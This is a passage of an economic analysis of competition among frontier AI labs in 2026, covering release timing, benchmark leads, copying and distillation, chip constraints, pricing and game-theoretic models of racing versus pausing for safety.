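1. Labs at parity release at short intervals, with a small advance each time. Level firms do the most research in the main step-by-step models, and each step they finish is worth selling immediately unless releases are expensive. More rivals should shorten the intervals further.

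2. As a lab's public lead widens, its releases become rarer and each one brings a larger jump in quality. The size of the jump helps to show what the lab has been doing. If it has merely slowed its research, the intervals grow but the jumps do not. If it has kept working and held the results back, both grow.

3. A leader that holds finished models releases them soon after a rival closes in. The clearest evidence would be a strong new model that appears within days or weeks of a rival's release, too soon for the leader to have trained it in response. A single case could be a coincidence, because labs at parity release often anyway.

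4. Laggards that have little hope of catching up make fewer releases at the frontier. If price competition is fierce, those still in the race should also skip models that would only match the leader, and wait until they can pass it.

In Borkovsky's model, a large lead can also provoke a burst of activity. The leader releases its stock quickly, the laggard does more research, and the gap shrinks. This contradicts the second and fourth predictions, under which both firms make fewer releases and the lead tends to last. The burst appeared when customers' tastes differed strongly, and even then in only two of the three equilibria Borkovsky found. It also requires the laggard to know how much the leader has in stock. It therefore seems less likely where labs sell close substitutes and keep their best models secret.

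## Estimating the model's inputs for frontier AI labs

To apply the step-by-step models to AI labs, we need estimates of the gap between the labs, the rate at which a laggard catches up by copying, and the profit a lab earns in each position. Independent testers measure the gap between released models fairly well. The other inputs take more guesswork, because labs disclose little about their unreleased systems or the profit each model earns.

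### The public gap between the leading labs

Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The testing company Artificial Analysis and the research group Epoch AI each publish an index that combines AI models' benchmark results. The scores below are from October and November 2026.

| Model | Lab | Artificial Analysis index | Epoch AI index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 65 | 174 |
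| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 59 | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 57 | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 55 | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 50 | 166 |

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that its score was a record. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra, which scores about 62 on a different index, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that it ranked second on 17 November, just ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.

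Converting a lead from points into months requires knowing how fast the best score rises. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed models by an average of eight points, or four months, since January 2026. That implies the best score rises about two points a month, so Fable 5.2's five-point lead at release equaled about two and a half months.

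Release dates give a more direct estimate of Google's lag, about six weeks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon, which Google released to the public on 13 October, had the same score as Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had come out about six weeks earlier. Argon was also three points behind the leaders, which at two points a month is again a lag of about six weeks.

These leads are short and often uncertain. Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index on 27 October. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported that Google had taken first place with a model available only to selected users. Anthropic regained the lead within two weeks. Epoch AI's statistical model gives GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Opus 5.5, although their rounded scores are the same.

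The ranking of models also depends on the task. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first. The best model for a customer who mainly needs one kind of work may therefore differ from the one at the top of an index.

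A single model can occupy several positions, depending on its effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, which cost about ten times as much per task. That 23-point gap is larger than the gap between any two models in the table.

### How far behind open-weight models are

For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score and the day the open model's weights (its trained settings) became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

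An open-weight model's lag at launch is better for estimating a catch-up rate than the lag on a later date. The launch lag measures a completed catch-up, while the later lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open-weight model. Raschka gives five launch lags, ranging from 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro to 175 for Ergo, with an average of 107 days, or three and a half months. All five are for flagship models, so a typical open-weight developer is probably further behind.

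Other measurements give quite different answers:

- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared models on cybersecurity benchmarks. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese lab Z.ai, scored between closed models from March and April.
- AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 was four months behind on narrow cybersecurity tasks and seven months behind on long simulated attacks.
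- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months from data on how long a task a model can complete.

### Why the lag depends on the benchmark

Developers can train a model on questions like those in a public benchmark, which raises its score more than its general ability. This may be why the lag is longer on private questions. In October, Artificial Analysis changed its index so that private questions or unpublished answers made up 60%. After the change, the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12. Some of that increase may come from harder tasks, which spread the scores out.

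The lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders improve. On Mozilla's figures, the length of task that closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can complete tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can. If the doubling time fell to four months, the same difference in ability would be a lag of 3.2 months. The lag in months can therefore shrink even when the difference in ability stays the same.

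Trends in a single index are also a poor guide. Dborin's *Prediction* showed that one index's trend implied open-weight models would catch up on 3 December 2026, while the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. Raschka's measurement of 93 days dates from the same day.

A lag of three to five months seems a reasonable estimate for general ability, but it could be twice as long for difficult work that developers cannot easily prepare for.

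### The internal gap

These measurements exclude models that a lab has finished but not released. The internal gap equals the public gap plus the leader's release delay minus the rival's. If the leader is one month ahead in public and holds its models for four months, while its rival holds its models for two, the leader is three months ahead internally. If the delays are swapped, the leader is one month behind internally.

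The labs' own announcements give a few minimum delays. Google gave Argon to partners 13 days before the public could use it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April 2026 and launched a model of the same class for general use in June. OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after initial training ended. OpenAI's launch announcement *GPT-6 Astra* says the model had already helped solve long-standing problems in mathematics, so researchers had been using it for some time before customers could.

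If release delays differ by even two months between labs, a lab that is six weeks behind in public could be ahead internally. The public rankings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore weak evidence of which one leads internally. They are better evidence that an open-weight lab is behind, because its delay would have to be several months longer than the leader's to make up for its public lag.

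Rivals face the same problem because they can't test a system they have no access to, though they can see that a partner has received a model or that a lab has announced a surprising result. Fudenberg and Koh cite 2026 work by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, on the difference between labs' deployed and internal capabilities. A lab could use its published results to exaggerate or hide its lead.

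### What a catch-up time measures

It is tempting to treat a lag of four months as a measure of how quickly a laggard can copy. But a laggard also does its own research. In the one-step model it draws level at the rate n−1 + h, so an average catch-up time of L months gives

n−1 + h = 1/L

With L = 4, the total rate is 0.25 per month. Very different combinations of research and copying would produce that rate.

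| Share of the catch-up rate from copying | h per month | n−1 per month | Catch-up time without copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.25 | 4 months |
| Half | 0.125 | 0.125 | 8 months |
| Four-fifths | 0.20 | 0.05 | 20 months |

The last column assumes that the laggard's own research stays the same. In the model, a laggard that could no longer copy would do more research, so the increase would be smaller.

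The model offers one way to separate the two. Easier copying shortens leads and lengthens ties, so the share of time an industry spends at parity, μ0, contains information about copying. Let k be 2μ0/(1 − μ0), which equals the laggard's catch-up rate divided by a level firm's effort. For very patient firms, the effort equations from the one-step model then give

h/(n−1 + h) = [√(1/Δ² − 1/Δ + k² + 2k) − 1/Δ]/k

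Neither the size of a step nor the unit of time affects the result. The table shows the share of the catch-up rate that comes from copying.

| Time at parity | Δ = 1/2 (full collusion) | Δ = 3/4 | Δ = 1 (price war) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Impossible | 24% | 50% |
| 33% | 24% | 52% | 73% |
| 50% | 58% | 79% | 91% |

If two labs are level half the time, copying must account for most of the laggard's progress. If they are level a third of the time, copying could account for between a quarter and three-quarters of it, depending on how hard the labs compete when they are level. The method also assumes that a laggard chooses its research effort freely, which may not be true of a lab that is short of chips.

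### How labs copy each other

Labs can learn from published papers and from staff who move between companies. A new employee may bring practical knowledge that no paper contains, but outsiders can hardly measure how much time that knowledge saves.

A lab can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) recounts that in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of doing this on a large scale. Anthropic counted more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and about 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, and attributed about 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data to train Kimi K3, which it released in July.

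Even a large number of exchanges does not tell us how much progress came from them. Taboga gives a reason to expect less from distillation on long tasks. Suppose that at each step the copying model has a small probability ε of departing from what the original would have done. The chance of at least one departure in a task of T steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^T

If the copying model has a 0.1% chance (ε) of leaving the original's path at each step, its chance of leaving at least once is about 10% in a 100-step task and 63% in a 1,000-step task. It has learned from the original's successful path, so it may not be able to recover after leaving it. Labs also hide much of the reasoning their models produce before an answer, so rivals have less to copy.

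AISI's results fit this argument, since Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was further behind on long simulated attacks than on narrow tasks. But Z.ai was not among the labs Anthropic accused, and training the model less on long tasks could produce the same pattern.

Downloading an open-weight model is a much more complete form of copying. A company with enough chips can start from Kimi K3.1 Pro even if its own research is a year behind. This makes the one-step model's limit on the gap more realistic than it first appears. Companies far behind can improve whenever the best open-weight model does, so the largest useful lead over them is a few months. They still need the capacity to serve the model to customers. Taboga notes that Moonshot itself had to pause new subscriptions soon after releasing K3 because demand exceeded its capacity.

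### When chips set a laggard's pace

A laggard may have a strong incentive to catch up but too few chips to do so. If chips limit its research effort to a maximum n̄, its actual effort is the smaller of n̄ and V0 − V−1, the value of drawing level. While this limit binds, a modest change in competition or profit does not affect the laggard's pace.

Chinese labs seem to be in this position. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Chinese labs could make up some of the difference by renting chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November 2026, however, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot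 expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to chips abroad entirely.

A lab facing such a rule has a reason to stress the harm, and the rule is too new for its effects to show up in the lags. If the forecast is right, though, Moonshot would release less often because it had fewer chips, however much it wanted to catch up, so its longer intervals would not be evidence of the Schumpeterian effect.

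The rule could also help to estimate how much of a laggard's progress comes from its own research and how much from copying. Suppose the rule halves the lab's own research but leaves copying unchanged, and catching up took four months before the rule. If the lab had copied nothing, the catch-up time would double to eight months. It would rise to 5.3 months if half the lab's progress came from copying, and to only 4.4 months if four-fifths did. But copying by distillation also uses chips, so the rule would slow copying too, and a large increase in the catch-up time would not prove that the lab had relied mainly on its own research.

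### Prices at the frontier

The degree of competition, Δ, compares the profit of level firms with the profit of a leader. Measuring it would require knowing what each model earns after the cost of running it. Prices are easier to observe, and the table gives list prices in dollars per million tokens. Labs charge software developers by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Text the model reads | Text it writes |
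|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | July | 10 | 50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 10 | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 8 | 40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 8 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 5 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September | 2 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 3 | 15 |

OpenAI and Anthropic charge the same for their strongest models, and both now charge 20% less than they did a few months ago. Equal prices could reflect a price war, or two firms that watch each other and avoid undercutting. The price cuts point towards a price war, but the cost of running the models may also have fallen.

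Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol at launch, when GPT-6 Astra also led Epoch AI's index. OpenAI reduced the price with GPT-6.2 Astra, after Anthropic had taken the lead. These price changes fit the idea that a lead lets a lab charge more, but one case is weak evidence.

Competition looks tougher among models just below the best one. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) found that GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below GPT-6 Astra at less than a quarter of the cost per task. OpenAI had already halved the price of the Sol line with GPT-6 Sol. When a lab sells a nearly equal model this cheaply, it limits what every lab, including itself, can charge for the best model.

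List prices also don't account for how much text a model uses to complete a task. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, compared with $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra. Much of the difference probably comes from extra computing, so a high cost per task does not necessarily mean a high profit.

### How easily customers switch

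Most data on switching comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use models from many labs through a single connection. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin found that applications there commonly used several models at once. Some new models mainly took users from rivals, while others mainly attracted new use.

Taboga estimates that closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 but only 23% in July. The four labs' traffic still almost tripled in those six months, because total use grew nearly eightfold. A laggard's release can therefore reduce a leading lab's market share without reducing its sales. This cannot happen in the basic step-by-step models, because they hold customers' total spending fixed.

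OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so these figures exaggerate how readily other customers would leave. A company may have connected a model to its databases and security systems, and may need a supplier it can hold legally responsible. A person who switches chatbots loses their conversation history. Even on OpenRouter, users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models in mid-2025 and $0.23 for open ones, although open models achieved about 90% of the performance. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a 1% price cut increases use by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. At that rate, a lab that cut its price would gain hardly any revenue and would have to process more text.

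This evidence suggests that Δ is well below 1 for subscriptions and large corporate contracts, and closer to 1 for developers who can switch models by changing a line of code. A single industry-wide value of Δ would mean little, but 3/4, the middle column of the copying table, is a sensible starting point.

Share prices can be used to estimate roughly how a lab's profit depends on its rank. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which scored close to the best closed models, shares in Zhipu AI, Z.ai's parent company, fell by 35% in two days and MiniMax's fell by 17%. Futures linked to the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5% and 2%. Z.ai previously had the best open-weight model, so Zhipu's fall fits the idea that a lab with similar products loses most when a rival passes it. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets that week and that the futures may be a poor guide to the labs' value.

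### Which state and case the figures suggest

A natural length for one step in the model is about two and a half months, the interval between Anthropic's releases of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. With steps of this length, the three leading labs are usually within one step of each other. Open-weight labs are one or two steps behind in general ability and between two and three steps behind in cybersecurity.

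This difference matters for laggards. In the earlier example where a laggard must catch up one step at a time, its effort is 0.61 when it is one step behind and only 0.20 when it is two behind. A measurement error of two or three months is therefore enough to make the model predict low effort from a lab instead of high effort. Predictions for the leading labs are less sensitive to such errors, since both a level firm and a leader one step ahead work hard in that version of the model.

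It is harder to tell whether tougher competition would speed up innovation. In the one-step model, it does if the firms are level more than a third of the time. If we treat labs within three points on Epoch AI's index as level, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all level in late October. Rivals this close are probably level more than a third of the time. If so, tougher competition would speed up innovation and, with Δ at 3/4, copying would account for more than half of a laggard's progress. But if any difference in score counts as a lead, the labs are hardly ever level, and the model implies that tougher competition would slow innovation.

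Better benchmarks would narrow the range of estimates but could not settle them, because the innovation models depend on what labs have built, and benchmarks mostly measure what labs have released. A lab whose released models are two months behind may have a finished, unreleased one that would put it level or ahead. It would then behave like a level firm or a leader, even though outsiders still considered it a laggard.

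## How compute, growing rewards and shared danger change the race

Step-by-step models assume that customers' total spending is fixed and that a firm does research only to win more of it. Neither assumption fits AI well. A more capable AI model may do work that no earlier model could do, and a lab can use it for research before selling it. Training also uses chips that could otherwise serve customers, and a disaster at one lab could ruin its rivals. Several AI race models from 2026 add one or more of these features, and some reverse the earlier predictions about leaders.

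### When each step ahead is worth more than the last

In the earlier release example, a leader holds back finished work because each extra step adds less profit than the one before. *The Power Game*, an unsigned draft from June 2026, assumes instead that each extra step adds more profit than the one before. A longer version, *Reliability, Compute Scarcity, and Frontier AI Races*, is also unsigned.

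The draft treats a task as a chain of k actions, any of which can ruin the task if it fails. An AI model with capability q completes the task with probability e^(−λk), where λ = e^(−q) falls as capability rises. Households want help with a fixed set of everyday tasks, so once a model does nearly all of them reliably, they gain almost nothing from a better one.

Businesses can choose longer tasks as models improve. Suppose a completed task is worth b·k^a, where a measures how fast value grows with length. The best length is then k = a/λ, which equals a·e^q, and the model's value to a business is

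A(q) = K·e^(aq)

where K is a constant. Each unit of capability multiplies this value by e^a, however capable the model already is.

When two labs compete on price, the leader earns the difference between the values of the two models and the laggard earns nothing. The draft divides this difference by the geometric mean of the two values, which gives e^(am/2) − e^(−am/2) for a gap of m steps. The table compares the result with the fixed-spending profits used earlier. Each step multiplies value by 1.5 in both rows, and the second row is scaled so that the first step is worth the same as in the first row.

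| Profit added by the step that takes the lead | from 0 to 1 | from 1 to 2 | from 2 to 3 | from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed spending | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Growing rewards | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.42 |

If a release must add at least 0.2, a leader with growing rewards should release every step as soon as it is ready, however long its lead. With fixed spending, a leader that finishes a step every three months releases after 3, 6 and 12 months and then stops.

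Growing rewards benefit a lagging lab less than one that is level with its rival. The draft assumes that a share s of business tasks pays only the first lab to solve them, while solutions to the remaining tasks can be sold repeatedly. A level lab's gain from taking a small lead is then proportional to 1 − 3s/4, and the gain to a lab slightly behind from drawing level is proportional to s/4. If s is one-half, the level lab gains five times as much. This resembles the price war in the one-step model, where firms compete hardest to break a tie.

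How fast a leader's rewards grow depends on the parameter a, which nobody seems to have measured. The longer version compares an AI model that can complete 137-minute tasks with one that can complete 24-hour tasks. The second model is worth about 3 times as much as the first if a is 0.5, 11 times if a is 1, and 110 times if a is 2. According to the draft's summary of results, if these business rewards disappeared, labs would lose their reason to race and imitation would close the gap. RAND, an American research organisation, has also modelled how economic feedback could turn a temporary lead in AI into a lasting one.

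### How training bids up the price of chips

In *The Power Game*, labs and households share a fixed number of chips, Q. Training uses T of them, and households spend a fixed amount W on the services the others provide. The rental price of a chip is therefore

R = W/(Q − T)

Compared with a market without training, the price of chips doubles when training takes half of them and rises tenfold when it takes 90%. The labs' total training bill is W in the first case and 9W in the second. Once chips are scarce, higher stakes mostly enrich chip owners, because the labs cannot train on more chips than exist. A lab that owns its chips faces the same cost, since it could have rented them out.

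Each lab's training also makes its rival's training more expensive. The draft does not model release dates, but scarce chips probably make releases more expensive too, since a chip training the next model cannot serve customers. Labs in a close race could therefore have a strong reason to release but few chips to spare for it.

The draft's equations have several equilibria, so they do not predict whether the gap will widen. In the longer version, some of the calculations that reached a stable solution kept the labs level, while in others one lab pulled ahead quickly. In the main example, labs at parity use 17% of all chips for training. Applying the price formula to advertised rental prices in the longer version gives a share of 72% or 93%, depending on which data centre project is used to estimate costs. The model is therefore best read as an explanation of why a leader might press on.

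### When a lab refuses to sell access

A lab that sells access to its model may help the buyer build a better one. In *The Power Game*, a leader can charge a buyer up to e^(am) times the cost of the service before the buyer does better with its own model. The leader then keeps a fraction 1 − e^(−am) of the buyer's spending E as profit. Selling is worthwhile if

E(1 − e^(−am)) ≥ ℓ·ΔV

where ℓ is the capability the buyer gains by learning from the model, and ΔV is what each unit of that capability costs the seller in future profit.

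Suppose a rival would spend $10 million on access, and what it learns would cost the seller $3 million. When the labs are level, the seller has no quality advantage to charge for, so it refuses. If the seller leads by one step (γ = 1.5), it keeps a third of the spending, about $3.3 million, which exceeds the $3 million loss, so it sells.

This is the opposite of the simple prediction for releases, that level labs release often and leaders hold back. Both could be right, because the access condition applies to buyers who are also competitors. Most customers of a chatbot will never train a rival model, so a level lab may do best to release widely while trying to keep competitors out. Refusing competitors access also protects a lab less when a third lab offers something just as good, a case the two-lab model leaves out.

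The prediction that a lab far ahead will sell is less certain. It requires ΔV to be small at large leads, but under the draft's growing rewards, extending a lead becomes more valuable as the lead grows. If the $3 million loss grew in line with that value, the leader would sell only while its model was worth about 1.4 to 40 times as much as the buyer's. Above that range it would refuse again, because it cannot keep more than 100% of what the buyer spends.

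### When a leader pauses for safety

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for labs to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The leaders of several rival companies soon supported the idea. Fudenberg and Koh ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down voluntarily.

In their model, two firms each choose a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm developing at full speed adds α to the growth rate of its own profit and subtracts a smaller amount, β, from its rival's.

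Suppose α is 60% a year, β is 40% and g is one-half. If both firms slow to half speed, each loses 30 percentage points of growth from its own progress but avoids 20 points of damage from its rival's. Each firm's net loss is therefore 10 points a year, or (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows alone loses 30 points, or (1 − g)α.

If the risk of disaster from racing is below 10% a year, both firms race. Between 10% and 30%, both racing and restraint are possible equilibria. The firms prefer restraint, but neither gains by slowing down while the other races. Above 30%, a firm would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing, so constant racing is no longer an equilibrium.

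When firms can choose to hold back, the firm that is behind still develops at full speed. A leader that is not too far ahead of safety research pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up. If safety research is too far behind, the leader would lose too much by waiting, so it keeps racing.

A leader can therefore slow down for a reason unrelated to weak competition. It would release less often and its rival would catch up, much as happens when a leader slows down because another step adds little profit. But once the firms are level, a step-by-step model predicts the fastest research, while this model predicts that both firms will continue at the pace of safety research.

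### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Restraint depends on each firm noticing when the other starts racing. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the fixed delay before deployment lets a firm build a lead in secret, and that lead lasts even if the rival then races too.

Their formula gives the longest delay the firms could tolerate. The table uses the growth rates above, a discount rate of 30% a year and a constant risk of disaster whenever the released technology is ahead of safety research. All of these figures are invented.

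| Risk of disaster from racing, per year | Longest hidden delay at which restraint can last |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | None |
| 12% | 6 months |
| 15% | 15 months |
| 20% | 35 months |
| 30% or more | Any |

Delays between finishing and releasing a model matter most when the danger is just high enough to make restraint worthwhile. In that range, a lab that tests finished models for longer before releasing them could weaken its rivals' trust that it is holding back on development. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could report on unreleased models, so that progress would stay hidden for less time even if models were released no earlier.

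The model leaves out one danger of secrecy because it assumes a system creates no risk until the firm deploys it. If systems used internally can also cause a disaster, a long delay before release does not protect anyone from them.

Fudenberg and Koh had studied the role of observation in an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), where a firm that stops can never restart. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither will pass the point where going further would not be worth the danger even if the rival stood still. A firm can stop there safely because it knows that its rival will see this and stop too.

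In one of their examples, both firms would stop at a technology level of about 1.0 if customers ignored which firm was ahead. When customers favour the more advanced firm, that firm stops somewhere between 1.9 and 3.5. Competition makes firms accept more danger in this example, but it does not make them race forever.

If firms are slow enough to learn that a rival has stopped, racing forever becomes an equilibrium, in which disaster is certain to happen eventually. Faster detection does not always help, because when each firm doubts that the other is rational, it can tempt both to wait for the other to stop first. The model assumes that stopping is permanent, which makes its firms more reluctant to stop first than AI labs would be, since labs can resume training after a pause.

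### How much of the speed comes from rivalry

Fudenberg and Koh show when firms race but do not estimate how much faster racing makes them. Gan (2026) estimates this in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In the model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint value. The probability of catastrophe is 75% when they race and 6% under the common rule.

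Gan compares the reduction in danger that a lab requires before it will accept one more month of delay. A common rule requires only r, the monthly discount rate. A racing lab requires

Nr + κ(N − 1)w

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize, and w is the prize's share of the industry's value. The discount rate counts N times because each lab bears only one Nth of the danger that its own speed creates. The last term is the contest for the prize.

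With three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and w = 0.5, a racing lab accepts each month of delay only if it lowers cumulative danger by at least about 8.3 percentage points. The contest accounts for 7.5 of those points. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 points is enough to justify a month's delay.

These results depend heavily on assumed inputs. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation. Gan chose κ so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, the share that produces the 18-month pace. Gan therefore attributes to the contest whatever part of the assumed speed the other forces cannot explain. If the assumed period were shorter than about 13 months, or the catastrophe probability below about 12%, no value of κ would reproduce that research share.

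The share of the extra danger attributed to the contest also depends on whether the contest is removed first or second in the calculation. Removing it first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule, but removing it second closes only 39%. If racing carried a 25% risk of catastrophe, the figures would be 69% and 20%. At that risk, the contest explains an average of 44% of the gap across the two orders, so Gan's finding that it explains most of the racing holds only at the high end of the range.

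Labs in this model choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot speed up or relax as a lead changes. The contest formula still suggests how they would respond if they could. With κ = 0.075 and three level labs, arriving one month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. The gain is 1.9 points for a lab one year ahead of two level rivals, and 1.4 points if it is two years ahead. A leader would therefore have little reason to relax until its lead was several years long, and the leads between today's labs are a few weeks or months.

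If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs in Gan's model would slow to the pace of the common rule. Instant copying has a similar but stronger effect in the 2001 step-by-step model, where it ends all research. Gan's labs would continue because they still gain from reaching the end of the period.

A promise by one lab achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab alone adopted the rule's research share, its two rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the reduction in danger would be 27% of what a rule for all three achieves. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The Accord commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast they develop, so in the model it does not change the speed of the race.

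### Whether falling behind makes people take risks

All these models assume that labs calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) studied how 338 people recruited online behaved in a simple race between two companies.

In each round, participants chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points. The winner then risked a setback that wiped out all earnings. The chance of a setback rose with the winner's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

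The results did not support either hypothesis that the researchers had registered in advance. Participants chose Unsafe about equally often when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, and their general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices.

The result in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a participant was ahead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant when the analysis included the participant's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant without it (p = 0.113). The same estimates imply that the effect disappears or slightly reverses for someone who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent. The opponent's last move was a much better predictor, with an Unsafe move nearly doubling the odds of an Unsafe reply.

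The rules may also explain part of the effect, since only winners and players who tied could suffer a setback. A participant who expected to lose could take the higher pay from Unsafe choices with little risk of a setback. In the Montreal race described earlier, where effort was costly, people who were behind tried less hard than those ahead. The two experiments are compatible if people who fall behind avoid costly effort but accept risks that will probably never affect them.

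A lab that has fallen behind might similarly shorten its safety tests and release sooner, even if it does no more research. This possibility is a reason to doubt that laggards will skip releases, but the experiment is only weak evidence for it. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeated the game with AI language models as players and found that they used more extreme strategies than people do, so it provides little evidence about how a lab's managers would behave.

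### When a model pays without being released

In the step-by-step innovation models, an innovation earns money only through sales. An AI lab can also benefit from a new model before releasing it, by using it to write code, run experiments and monitor training.

OpenAI researchers gave the company's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The agents completed an estimated 46% of them without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* on 18 November. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over 250 working days. Research has not sped up by the same proportion. Even if all research consisted of such tasks and the agents did their share instantly, completing 46% of them would make research at most 1.85 times as fast.

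Using their own AI models for research gives all labs an extra reason to advance, and this matters most to a leader whose sales have little room to grow. In the 2001 model's price-war example, research effort is 0.731 at parity and 0.196 for a leader three steps ahead. If a new AI model's usefulness for later research adds 0.1 to the value of every step and nothing else changes, effort rises by 14% at parity and 51% for the leader.

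The effect on releases is less clear. A lab gets the internal benefit whether or not it sells the model, so this benefit gives it no reason to release. Serving customers takes chips away from research, and a public model can also help rival researchers, so a release must bring in more profit to be worthwhile. But faster research fills the unreleased stock sooner.

The earlier example, with releases after 3, 6 and 12 months, can show these effects together. If internal use raises the profit a release must add from 0.2 to 0.25 but shortens the wait for each step from three months to two, the lab releases after 2, 6 and 16 months. Its first release comes a month earlier, but its third comes four months later, after eight steps instead of four. A lab that needs revenue to buy chips would have a reason to release sooner.

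Internal use also complicates any agreement to slow down. A promise to release less often would not be enough, because a lab could keep it and still use each unreleased model to build the next one faster. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI post, from September, about using AI to speed up the company's research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown across the industry.

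## Does the release record fit the predictions?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released 25 flagship models between February 2025 and November 2026. That gives 22 intervals between consecutive flagships from the same lab, which is a small sample for testing four predictions.

### Which releases count

A model counts as a flagship if the lab presented it at launch as the strongest general-purpose model that ordinary paying customers could use. This definition includes public previews but excludes coding versions, models that only selected organisations can use, and cheaper lines such as Google's Flash models.

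Most of the dates come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, Anthropic's *Release notes* and Google's changelog for developers. The numbers are days since the lab released its previous flagship.

| OpenAI | Days | Anthropic | Days | Google | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, 16 Apr 2025 | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | – | Gemini 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb 2025 | – |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 | 48 |
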